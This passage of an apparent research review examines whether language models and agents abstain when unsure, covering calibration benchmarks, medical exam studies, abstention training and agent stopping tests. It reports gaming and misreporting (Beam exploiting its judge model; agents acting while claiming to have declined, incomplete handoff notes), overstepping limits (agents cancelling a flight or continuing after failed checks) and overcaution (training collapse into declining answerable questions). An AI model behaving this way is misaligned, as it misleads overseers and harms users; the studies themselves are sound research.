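A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If its errors were equally common in both directions, they would make differences look smaller, so a true fall from 80% to 50% would appear as a fall from 73% to 50%. It would be worse if the judge made more errors on responses from one kind of model than another. The researchers checked it on responses from two ordinary models, so it could be less accurate on those from reasoning models.

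Newer models may do better on these questions, but a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is not evidence that they do. Argon can abstain when it doesn't know a court case, but it might still calculate a dose without first asking for the dog's weight.

### Stated confidence

A model that answers can still warn the user by stating low confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were exact calculations, and a quarter asked for particular words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest asked for facts that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on a certain day.

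The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given at 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875 on average.

The last column below shows the score each model would have received if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that beats this score must have tended to be more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

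| | Right | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

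The best models matched the volunteer, who had internet access but only one minute per question. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Newer models did not always improve on older ones, and Flash-Lite is an example. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it would have done much better by giving 55% every time.

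Yet even Flash-Lite was not overconfident on the unknowable questions. Models seem to recognise a question that nobody could answer from memory. Flash-Lite was most overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the words from books, where a model might well have known the answer. A question about a rare tumour is more like the one about *Harry Potter*, because nothing in its wording suggests that it can't be answered from memory.

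The unknowable questions were also guessable. The better models stated 25% confidence, as they should for a blind guess, but were right far more often, so they scored as underconfident. The volunteer got only 28% right. The answer options may have given the models clues, for instance if one colour is more common for kiosks. This is a risk in any multiple-choice test that uses unknowable questions.

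The models had to choose an option, so the test provides little evidence about whether they would otherwise have declined. Some did refuse, most often GPT-5 Nano (19% of the time), but most refusals on the questions about books were over copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence.

### Confidence on medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident.

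The gap also depended on the specialty. Averaged over the models, it was 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 90%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 points, so the 14-point gap is probably not due to chance. But it may not reflect missing knowledge. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and they suggest that questions in preventive medicine may have less clear-cut answers. Whatever the cause, a hospital that set one threshold from the overall results would accept more confident errors in some departments than in others.

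In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise suspicion of a brain bleed, but the patient was born without a brain. Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, but 53 of these included an option to seek more information.

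Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%. OpenAI's o1 got 48%, and in one case it recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. To measure confidence, Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age slightly. The models' answers agreed with each other much more often than they were correct, so the models often repeated the same mistake. On the 20 questions that most of the doctors missed, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight.

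The models date from 2024, and the scores are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary practice because the researchers designed these questions to mislead them. But a rare disease that looks like a common one is misleading in a similar way.

A model that often declines to answer can still get many of its remaining answers wrong. In an older study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 22,000 questions about medical statistics, such as how often a disease causes a given symptom. Every question included the option "I do not know". GPT-4 chose it for under 4% of the questions and Claude for 36%, but Claude was only slightly more accurate on the questions it answered (61%, against 57% for GPT-4).

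In the published counts, GPT-4 answered 7,348 of the questions that Claude declined and got 51% of them right, compared with 60% of the questions that both models answered. The questions Claude declined were therefore only a little harder than average, at least for GPT-4. Avnat and colleagues also found no significant relation between how often the models answered in each area of medicine and how accurate they were there, but with so few areas to compare, the test could have missed a moderate one.

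### Languages with little training text

Directly measuring whether models know their limits on rare diseases is hard because it takes many questions with known answers. Avnat and colleagues drew their questions from more than 50,000 publications, but of the 61,323 questions labelled by how common the disorder is, only 2,531 were about the least common group. Languages with little text on the internet are easier to study because researchers can translate the same questions into them and compare the results.

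*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared models' accuracy and confidence in English and 16 African languages. The main comparison tested seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 exam questions professionally translated from English. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English, and the models' confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of confidence, where 50% is no better than chance.

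| Confidence score | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 82% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 71% | 54% |

The models' confidence also did not fall nearly enough to match their accuracy in the African languages. Their stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, while confidence measured by token probability differed by 43. The models got fewer than half of the questions right, so the 56-point gap must come mainly from overconfidence. In English, the two kinds of confidence were about equally well calibrated.

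Grimbly then measured the share of questions a model could answer in an African language, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. It would have been 51% if the models had ranked all their correct answers above their wrong ones, so lack of knowledge and poor ranking each accounted for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Recalibration cut the average gap between token probability and accuracy from 43 points to about 5, but it left the 7.6% unchanged because it kept the answers in the same order.

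The poor ranking may not be specific to African languages. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, token probability ranked answers even worse (54%). When Grimbly kept only enough hard English questions to match the accuracy in the African languages, the difference in ranking almost disappeared. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the difference remained, but the models still answered fewer of those questions correctly in the African languages. These results don't show whether weak confidence or hard questions cause the poor ranking. In either case, the ranking is poor where the model knows little, and that matters more than the cause to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's confidence.

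Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty. Larger models didn't close the gap, because the extra size improved their performance much more in English than in African languages. Grimbly did not test the leading commercial models, which may be better at these languages.

### Does confidence follow the evidence?

As a patient's test results arrive, a model should become more confident only when a new result makes a correct diagnosis more likely. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested this in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* by showing models the same case with different parts of the record. They had the model answer each version ten times to measure its chance of success. Separately, they asked the model whether the information was enough and recorded the probability it gave to answering now instead of seeking more, which measures both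 its confidence and how likely it is to decline.

One case was a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage, but only a biopsy confirms the cause. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The last column shows its confidence after the researchers trained it on other cases with varying amounts of evidence.

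| Evidence shown | Answers right | Original confidence | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| All of the above | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The model's original confidence was lowest when the evidence was weakest, but it fell by only 4 points while the success rate fell by 80 points. With just the history, the model would almost always have given a diagnosis, and four in five of those diagnoses would have been wrong.

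On questions that required three linked facts from encyclopedia articles, the model's confidence before training depended on how much evidence it had, and largely not on whether the decisive piece was included. Its confidence rose with every relevant article, whether or not that article made the question answerable. With the first two of the three articles, it was right 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71%. It was about as confident with any two of the articles, although it usually answered correctly only if the last one was among them.

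Stated confidence followed the evidence only loosely. On the exam cases, the correlation between changes in stated confidence and changes in the success rate was between 0.29 and 0.37 for the four models tested, where 1 is a perfect match. On records of real emergency patients, it was as low as 0.10 for the smallest model. A high confidence threshold was also a poor safeguard. When a model answered only the 10% of exam cases in which it stated the most confidence, it got 74% right, compared with 73% when it answered the top 30%.

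## Can instructions or training make language models abstain at the right times?

To stop a model from answering when it will probably be wrong, developers can state the penalty for an error in the instructions or train the model to decline. Most of the tests that developers compete on reward guessing, which works against both methods.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The penalty L is then zero, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. But under WildBench's 10-point scoring guide, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a response with factual errors could score 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds the same incentive to guess in four older benchmarks. On one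 of them, MMLU, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often they are wrong. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while its GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, but it also got 76.7% wrong. Guessing gave it about 6 more right answers per 100 questions and about 56 more wrong ones, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

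### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule with every question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested this on the same questions with four leading models from late 2025, using thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). The instructions expressed the threshold as a reward for abstaining, so at 75%, an abstention earned three-quarters of the credit for a right answer.

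The table gives the average score per question at L = 1, where a model that always abstains scores zero. The check, described earlier, has the model answer twice and abstain if its answers are inconsistent.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
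| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, though the check helped Gemini and GPT-5 more. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but still far too little. Without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so each would have done better by declining every question. More than 25% of the answers they gave at the 75% threshold must have been wrong, and more than 10% at the 90% threshold.

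In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less to penalties. They gave ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, questions with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, and telling them to use it when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

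Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, by withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below L/(1 + L), the threshold implied by the penalty L. The table shows the effect for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to be comparable across penalties, and always abstaining would score zero.

| Model | Model decides | Outside threshold decides |
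|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The outside threshold helped all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that they did not use in their decisions. All ten still scored below zero, because a threshold can't correct confidence that is too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 89%, and its average calibration error was 50 percentage points.

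It isn't clear why the penalty had no effect on these models while the threshold did affect Kalai and colleagues' four models. Those four were mostly larger, and their instructions stated the threshold, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work it out. However, Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small test with penalties.

### A high abstention rate can mislead

A model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be reacting to the wording rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two by varying the threshold and the wording independently. The study tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each saved at three stages of training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

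| Instructions | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With a line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line in place, and also reduced it slightly without the line. At 75%, a request for brief replies cut abstention to 9%, while a line that permitted abstention without stating a threshold raised it to 55%.

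Some decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's estimate of its chance of being correct stays the same, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%.

Abstaining on over 90% of questions at every threshold is not inconsistent in this way, and it would be correct if, for nearly every question, the model had less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of one model, OLMo 3 7B, declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold and got only 32% of those right when forced to answer. But the 32% is an average over questions the model knew and questions it didn't. When Moon had the checkpoints evaluate their own answers and calibrated the results, a 50% threshold applied outside the model let them answer 46% of the questions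 and get 71% of those right.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right. Moon tested this by telling them the probability that an answer was correct and asking whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers to real questions, with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

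An outside threshold avoids this problem but needs labelled questions like the ones the model will face. With such labels, it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, but there was no clear difference at 75%. Moon then calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions in this study ranged evenly from popular subjects to obscure ones. At 75%, it let the models answer 29% of the questions and scored worse than both the "I abstain" line and always abstaining. When it was calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still did well at 50%. A hospital that calibrates on common diseases and then sees rare ones is probably closer to the first case, which is more dangerous.

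The number of labels also matters. For OLMo 3 7B, a 75% threshold calibrated on 100 labelled questions scored worse than always abstaining, while one calibrated on 200 scored slightly better. These models are small, and the best current ones may not respond to wording in the same way.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest abstention training changes the answers a model learns to imitate. *R-Tuning* (2023) fine-tunes a model to express uncertainty about questions beyond its knowledge. Its main version keeps the correct answer in the training example and adds a statement of certainty or uncertainty, while another version teaches the model to refuse outright. The second version very often refused unanswerable questions, while models with ordinary fine-tuning rarely did.

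These labels describe what one model knows at one moment, so they become outdated if the model learns more. They also depend on what counts as not knowing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a version of this method that sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the label with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A question the model got right once in 256 attempts therefore counted as known, which may have taught the model to answer questions it would almost always get wrong.

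An alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the L = 1 rule. Their training method samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a group of four contains one right answer, two wrong ones and an abstention, the average reward is −0.25, so training encourages the abstention. If the group contains three right answers and an abstention, the average is 0.75, so training discourages the abstention. The model learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling them in advance.

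The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. The selective error is calculated from the published averages.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 32% | 53% | 15% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 25% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 20% | 33% | 47% | 63% |
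| Rewards of +1 and −1 only | 37% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 31% | 21% | 48% | 40% |

The model trained with "I don't know" labels declined nearly half the questions but was no more accurate on the rest than the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model's answers worse, and the abstentions only offset that damage. The model trained with three rewards gave almost as many right answers as the original and less than half as many wrong ones. A selective error of 40% is still far too high for medicine, where L is usually well above 1.

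A further refinement rewards confidence that matches the results. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts half the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome from the reward, so a wrong answer earns −1.41 at 90% confidence but −1.05 at 30%. The reward for abstaining also depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. An abstention earns about +0.44 if one of six attempted answers is right, and about −0.44 if five are right. In tests where models answered from supplied documents, the method reduced average calibration error by 30.8%.

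### How training can silence a model

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing errors can train a model to decline almost every question, including ones it can answer. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L = 9 points, and declining scores zero. A model that gets 60% of its training questions right would average 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3 points per question by answering them all, so it would score better by declining them all. Ideally, it would learn to decline only the questions on which it has less than a 90% chance of being right. But its tendency to abstain depends partly on features that all questions share, so learning to decline hard questions also makes it decline easy ones.

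Once the model rarely answers, it has few right answers from which to learn that answering can pay. If it answers with probability p, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.01 when p is 1%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should raise the answer rate again, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. The average reward still rises from −3 towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

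Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, by training it on a mixture of easy and hard questions. They tracked 500 easy questions outside the training set, which the model got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers removed the rewards on the hard questions, the median probability stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

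Many training methods subtract the group's average reward from each reward, then divide the result by the spread of rewards in the group. This can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty, because a larger penalty increases the spread. If a model abstains seven times out of eight and gives one wrong answer, the adjusted reward for that answer is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1, and a developer who set it to 9 to get a 90% threshold gets a 50% threshold instead.

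Che and colleagues recommend requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence during training, and rewarding it for both correctness and calibration. The system applies a confidence threshold only when it is in use. This raised the small model's answer rate from 47% to about 80% while also improving its accuracy and calibration. They read the confidence from the model's hidden states, so they have not shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

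The collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues deliberately chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. They suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided the collapse because L was 1 and their training questions were probably easier relative to the penalty. For rare diseases, though, a realistic training set would combine a high penalty with many questions the model gets wrong, which are the conditions for collapse.

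### Does abstention training teach abstention?

A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it is better at choosing when to decline or because the training has improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues, whose cautious and bold models appeared in the first section, separated these effects in October 2026.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong before training. Afterwards, it declines 30, of which it would originally have got 24 wrong, and on the others it corrects a net 4 errors. That leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 errors among 70 answers, or 17%. Without the 4 corrections, the selective error would be 16 out of 70, or 23%. In general, if r is the original error rate, c the answer rate, g the net number of corrections divided by the number of answers, and d the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong, the selective error is

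r/c − g − d(1 − c)/c.

At a fixed answer rate, abstention training can therefore help only by increasing g, which measures better answering, or d, which measures better declining.

Zhang and colleagues compared the +1, 0, −1 reward method with a confidence threshold applied to the original model, with both methods answering the same share of questions. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. When the threshold used average token probability, 59% of the declined questions were ones the original model got wrong. When it used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, the figure was 85%. The figure for the reward-trained models was 84%, so they were no better at choosing what to decline than the threshold based on semantic entropy. Their remaining advantage was better answers, with net corrections equal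 to about 5% of the answers given.

This suggested a simpler method, called TAPS, which trains the model only to answer correctly and then uses an outside score to decide which answers to withhold. The table gives the average selective error over the nine combinations of model and question set, and each row matches the answer rates of a different kind of abstention training. The outside score in these results comes from a probe on the model's hidden states. UCPO is a reward method designed to keep answer rates from collapsing.

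| Abstention training | Trained to abstain | Original model with probe | Trained for accuracy, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Rewards of +1, 0 and −1 (TruthRL) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A probe on the original model outperformed two of the three kinds of abstention training. Training the model for accuracy improved the probe further, so that it slightly outperformed the three-reward method. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the three-reward method with different rewards for abstaining. TAPS did better in 17 of the 27 comparisons, and its average lead across all 27 was 1.5 percentage points. That lead came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on which TAPS was ahead by 5 points. On the other two models, it was behind by an average of 0.3 points.

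The stronger argument for an outside threshold is that a hospital can raise it for a dangerous decision and lower it for a trivial one, whereas a model trained to abstain has one built-in answer rate. Retraining with different rewards for abstaining did little to change that rate. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the ideal thresholds are 25%, 50% and 75%, so the three versions should have behaved very differently, but Qwen3-8B answered 20%, 20% and 19% of the PopQA questions. In eight of the nine combinations, the answer rates differed by less than 5 points, and in the ninth, the model answered more when the reward for abstaining was higher. Some answer rates were high, with Llama-3.1-8B answering at least 90% of the TriviaQA questions in every version.

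Outside scores can also become less reliable, because training a model for accuracy can damage its confidence signals. After such training, Llama's token probability, self-evaluation and semantic entropy often became worse at ranking answers, so Zhang and colleagues had to retrain the probe on the new model to keep its performance.

### A developer's version

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes abstention training in a much larger model. Reflection generated short factual questions from Beam's training text and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to L = 1. These questions made up about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks.

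The initial model rarely abstained, so there was little abstention to reward. Reflection first fine-tuned it on examples that were about two-thirds abstentions and one-third right answers, chosen according to which questions an earlier version of Beam could and couldn't answer. For reinforcement learning, Reflection dropped questions on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward, since the model would have learned nothing from them. Such filtering wouldn't prevent a collapse like the one Che and colleagues describe. In their analysis, preventing it requires changing the rewards or how training adjusts them.

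An earlier reward had five levels, from confidently right to confidently wrong, with hedged answers in between. The model that judged Beam's responses inferred confidence from their wording, and Beam learned to exploit that model. Reflection switched to three levels and counted hedged answers as abstentions.

Beam made confident errors less often as training progressed, while its accuracy on questions it could already answer stayed roughly the same. Training also made longer reasoning less likely to turn an abstention into a wrong answer. Of the test questions that Beam declined when reasoning briefly, it answered 41% incorrectly when reasoning at length before training, and 12% afterwards. Reflection states that the training changed when the model answers without changing its underlying knowledge.

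### Does trained abstention carry over?

A hospital can't train a model to abstain on every rare disease, so it would have to hope that abstention learned on other questions carries over. Beam provides some evidence that it can. Reflection also tracked Beam's answers to 600 AA-Omniscience questions, which were not part of this training, and reports fewer hallucinations and more abstentions. But Beam's training questions came from a broad collection of web text, so this is stronger evidence that abstention carries over to new questions than to new subjects.

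Moon's training experiments are less encouraging. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on trivia questions with stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, training it to answer only when its calibrated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. The model then answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, but at 75%, a threshold absent from both versions' training, neither did better than abstaining on every question.

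The learned abstention also depended on the exact instructions. When Moon added a line asking for replies of a few words, the first version's answer rate at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to over 90%. Training on four thresholds didn't prevent this. A hospital that asked for short replies to fit a form could unknowingly stop the model from abstaining. On a separate set of 300 factual questions, the first version avoided wrong answers at the 75% and 90% thresholds only by declining every question, which made it useless at those settings.

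Further tests suggested that OLMo had learned which questions are hard for models in general rather than which ones it could answer itself. Labels based on another model's knowledge worked about as well as labels based on its own. Recognizing generally hard questions could still help with an obviously obscure disease, but not with a question that looks ordinary and falls in a gap in the model's knowledge. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better in a single training run. It beat always abstaining at the unseen 75% threshold, and labels based on its own knowledge worked better than those based on another model's.

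Habits learned in training can also carry over to situations where developers don't want them. Reflection trained Beam on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing facts, and Beam then asked unnecessary questions in other conversations until the developers penalised this. The habit of answering may spread in the same way. Ravikumar cites experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools that weren't available. The training rewarded models for producing a number and never for declining to answer.

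Different reasons for abstaining may also need separate training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that imitation training made the model they studied worse at abstaining when a question lacked a necessary fact. None of these studies trained a model to abstain on common diseases and then tested it on rare ones, the kind of transfer a hospital would need.

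## Do AI agents stop when they lack the evidence to go on?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as web search or a booking system. A chatbot that fails to decline when it should gives the user a wrong answer, but an agent can also take a harmful action, such as cancelling an appointment. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to cancel a patient's biopsy and book an earlier one. If the agent can't access the calendar, it should decline at the start. If two patients share the name, it should pause and ask which one the hospital means. It should look for an earlier slot before cancelling anything, and if there is none, stop midway and keep the original appointment.

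Tools also let an agent gather more evidence instead of acting or stopping, but this helps only if the agent can tell whether the evidence bears on the decision. Suppose a correct action earns 1 point, an error loses L = 9 points, and the agent is 80% likely to be right. Acting earns 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 point on average, and stopping earns zero. If a check uses up 0.1 points and settles the question, the agent can act only when it is right and earn 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average. If the check reveals nothing but the agent becomes more confident and acts anyway, it earns −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 points on average.

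### Pairs of tasks that need opposite decisions

An agent that refuses every task never does anything harmful, so a fair test has to penalise blanket refusal. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are the same except for one change that makes the second impossible or unwise, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the first task and explicitly declines the second or asks for clarification.

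Agents that always act or always refuse therefore score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The table shows results for three of the 17 models tested.

| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
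| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models are effectively tied, but a hospital where wrong actions do serious harm would probably prefer Opus because it abstained more reliably. Three reviewers each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed, so task design doesn't explain the low scores.

The models did best when they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more careful when an action would change something, abstaining correctly on 58.5% of those tasks and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. Under the rule from the first section, they should be more cautious when errors do more harm.

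In about 18% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent held back but never clearly said so, which would leave a user waiting. In 20%, it went ahead. In 2.6%, it took the action but claimed to have declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Some problems appeared only during the task, and in 74% of the failures on such problems, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output.

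Luo, Wen and Wang's *Agentic Abstention* (2026) adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering. According to Liu and colleagues, some of its tasks are infeasible as written, while others turn out to be infeasible after the agent has started, for instance because the shop doesn't have the item. The paper measures whether agents stop and how quickly.

### Carrying on after a failed check

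Newer models have the same problem. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on industrial data, where engineers have explicit rules about when an analysis is valid. For example, they must check a measuring gauge before using its readings to study variation in a product. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, the agent should not go on to the next analysis. The benchmark includes versions of the data that pass such checks and versions that fail them.

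The agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course at the same decision points. They usually had the information they needed. In 272 of the cases that called for stopping or changing course, the agent had correctly reported the check's result, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them.

The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent later discards the result. Quality-control experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of these cases, with a plausible range of 31% to 61%. That figure, though still very high, is a better guide to the harm than the 81% failure rate.

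The agents' original instructions did not say that stopping could count as finishing the job. When Peng and colleagues added this, the top-ranked agent correctly stopped or changed course 79% of the time, up from 23%, but correctly continued only 67% of the time, down from 82%. Because 52 decisions called for stopping or changing course and 248 called for continuing, the agent gained about 29 correct decisions and lost about 37. The change is therefore worthwhile only if continuing wrongly does at least 1.3 times as much harm as stopping needlessly. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on decisions to stop or change course, with no drop in correct decisions to continue. Even with permission to stop, 12 of the 13 agents made the right decision less than half the time when a check had failed.

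Coding agents also persist when they can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into software repair tasks, such as a folder the agent couldn't write to. They marked the step at which each agent had seen enough to know what was wrong, which came after an average of 7.5 of the 80 permitted steps. When the agent needed outside help, it gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% it kept going until it ran out of steps.

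A tool for handing the task to a person cut this kind of failure from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led to a few premature handoffs, and one model rarely used it. Over a third of the handoff notes gave only a partial account of what the agent had done and verified, so the person taking over might have to repeat the work.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar gap in agents that look things up. The agents judged a failing source's results useless but rarely stopped consulting it. An external stopping rule raised their success in most tests, though one result for Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly missed statistical significance. In the last section, applying an external threshold to models' stated confidence likewise worked better than leaving the models to act on it themselves.

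### Evidence that only looks relevant

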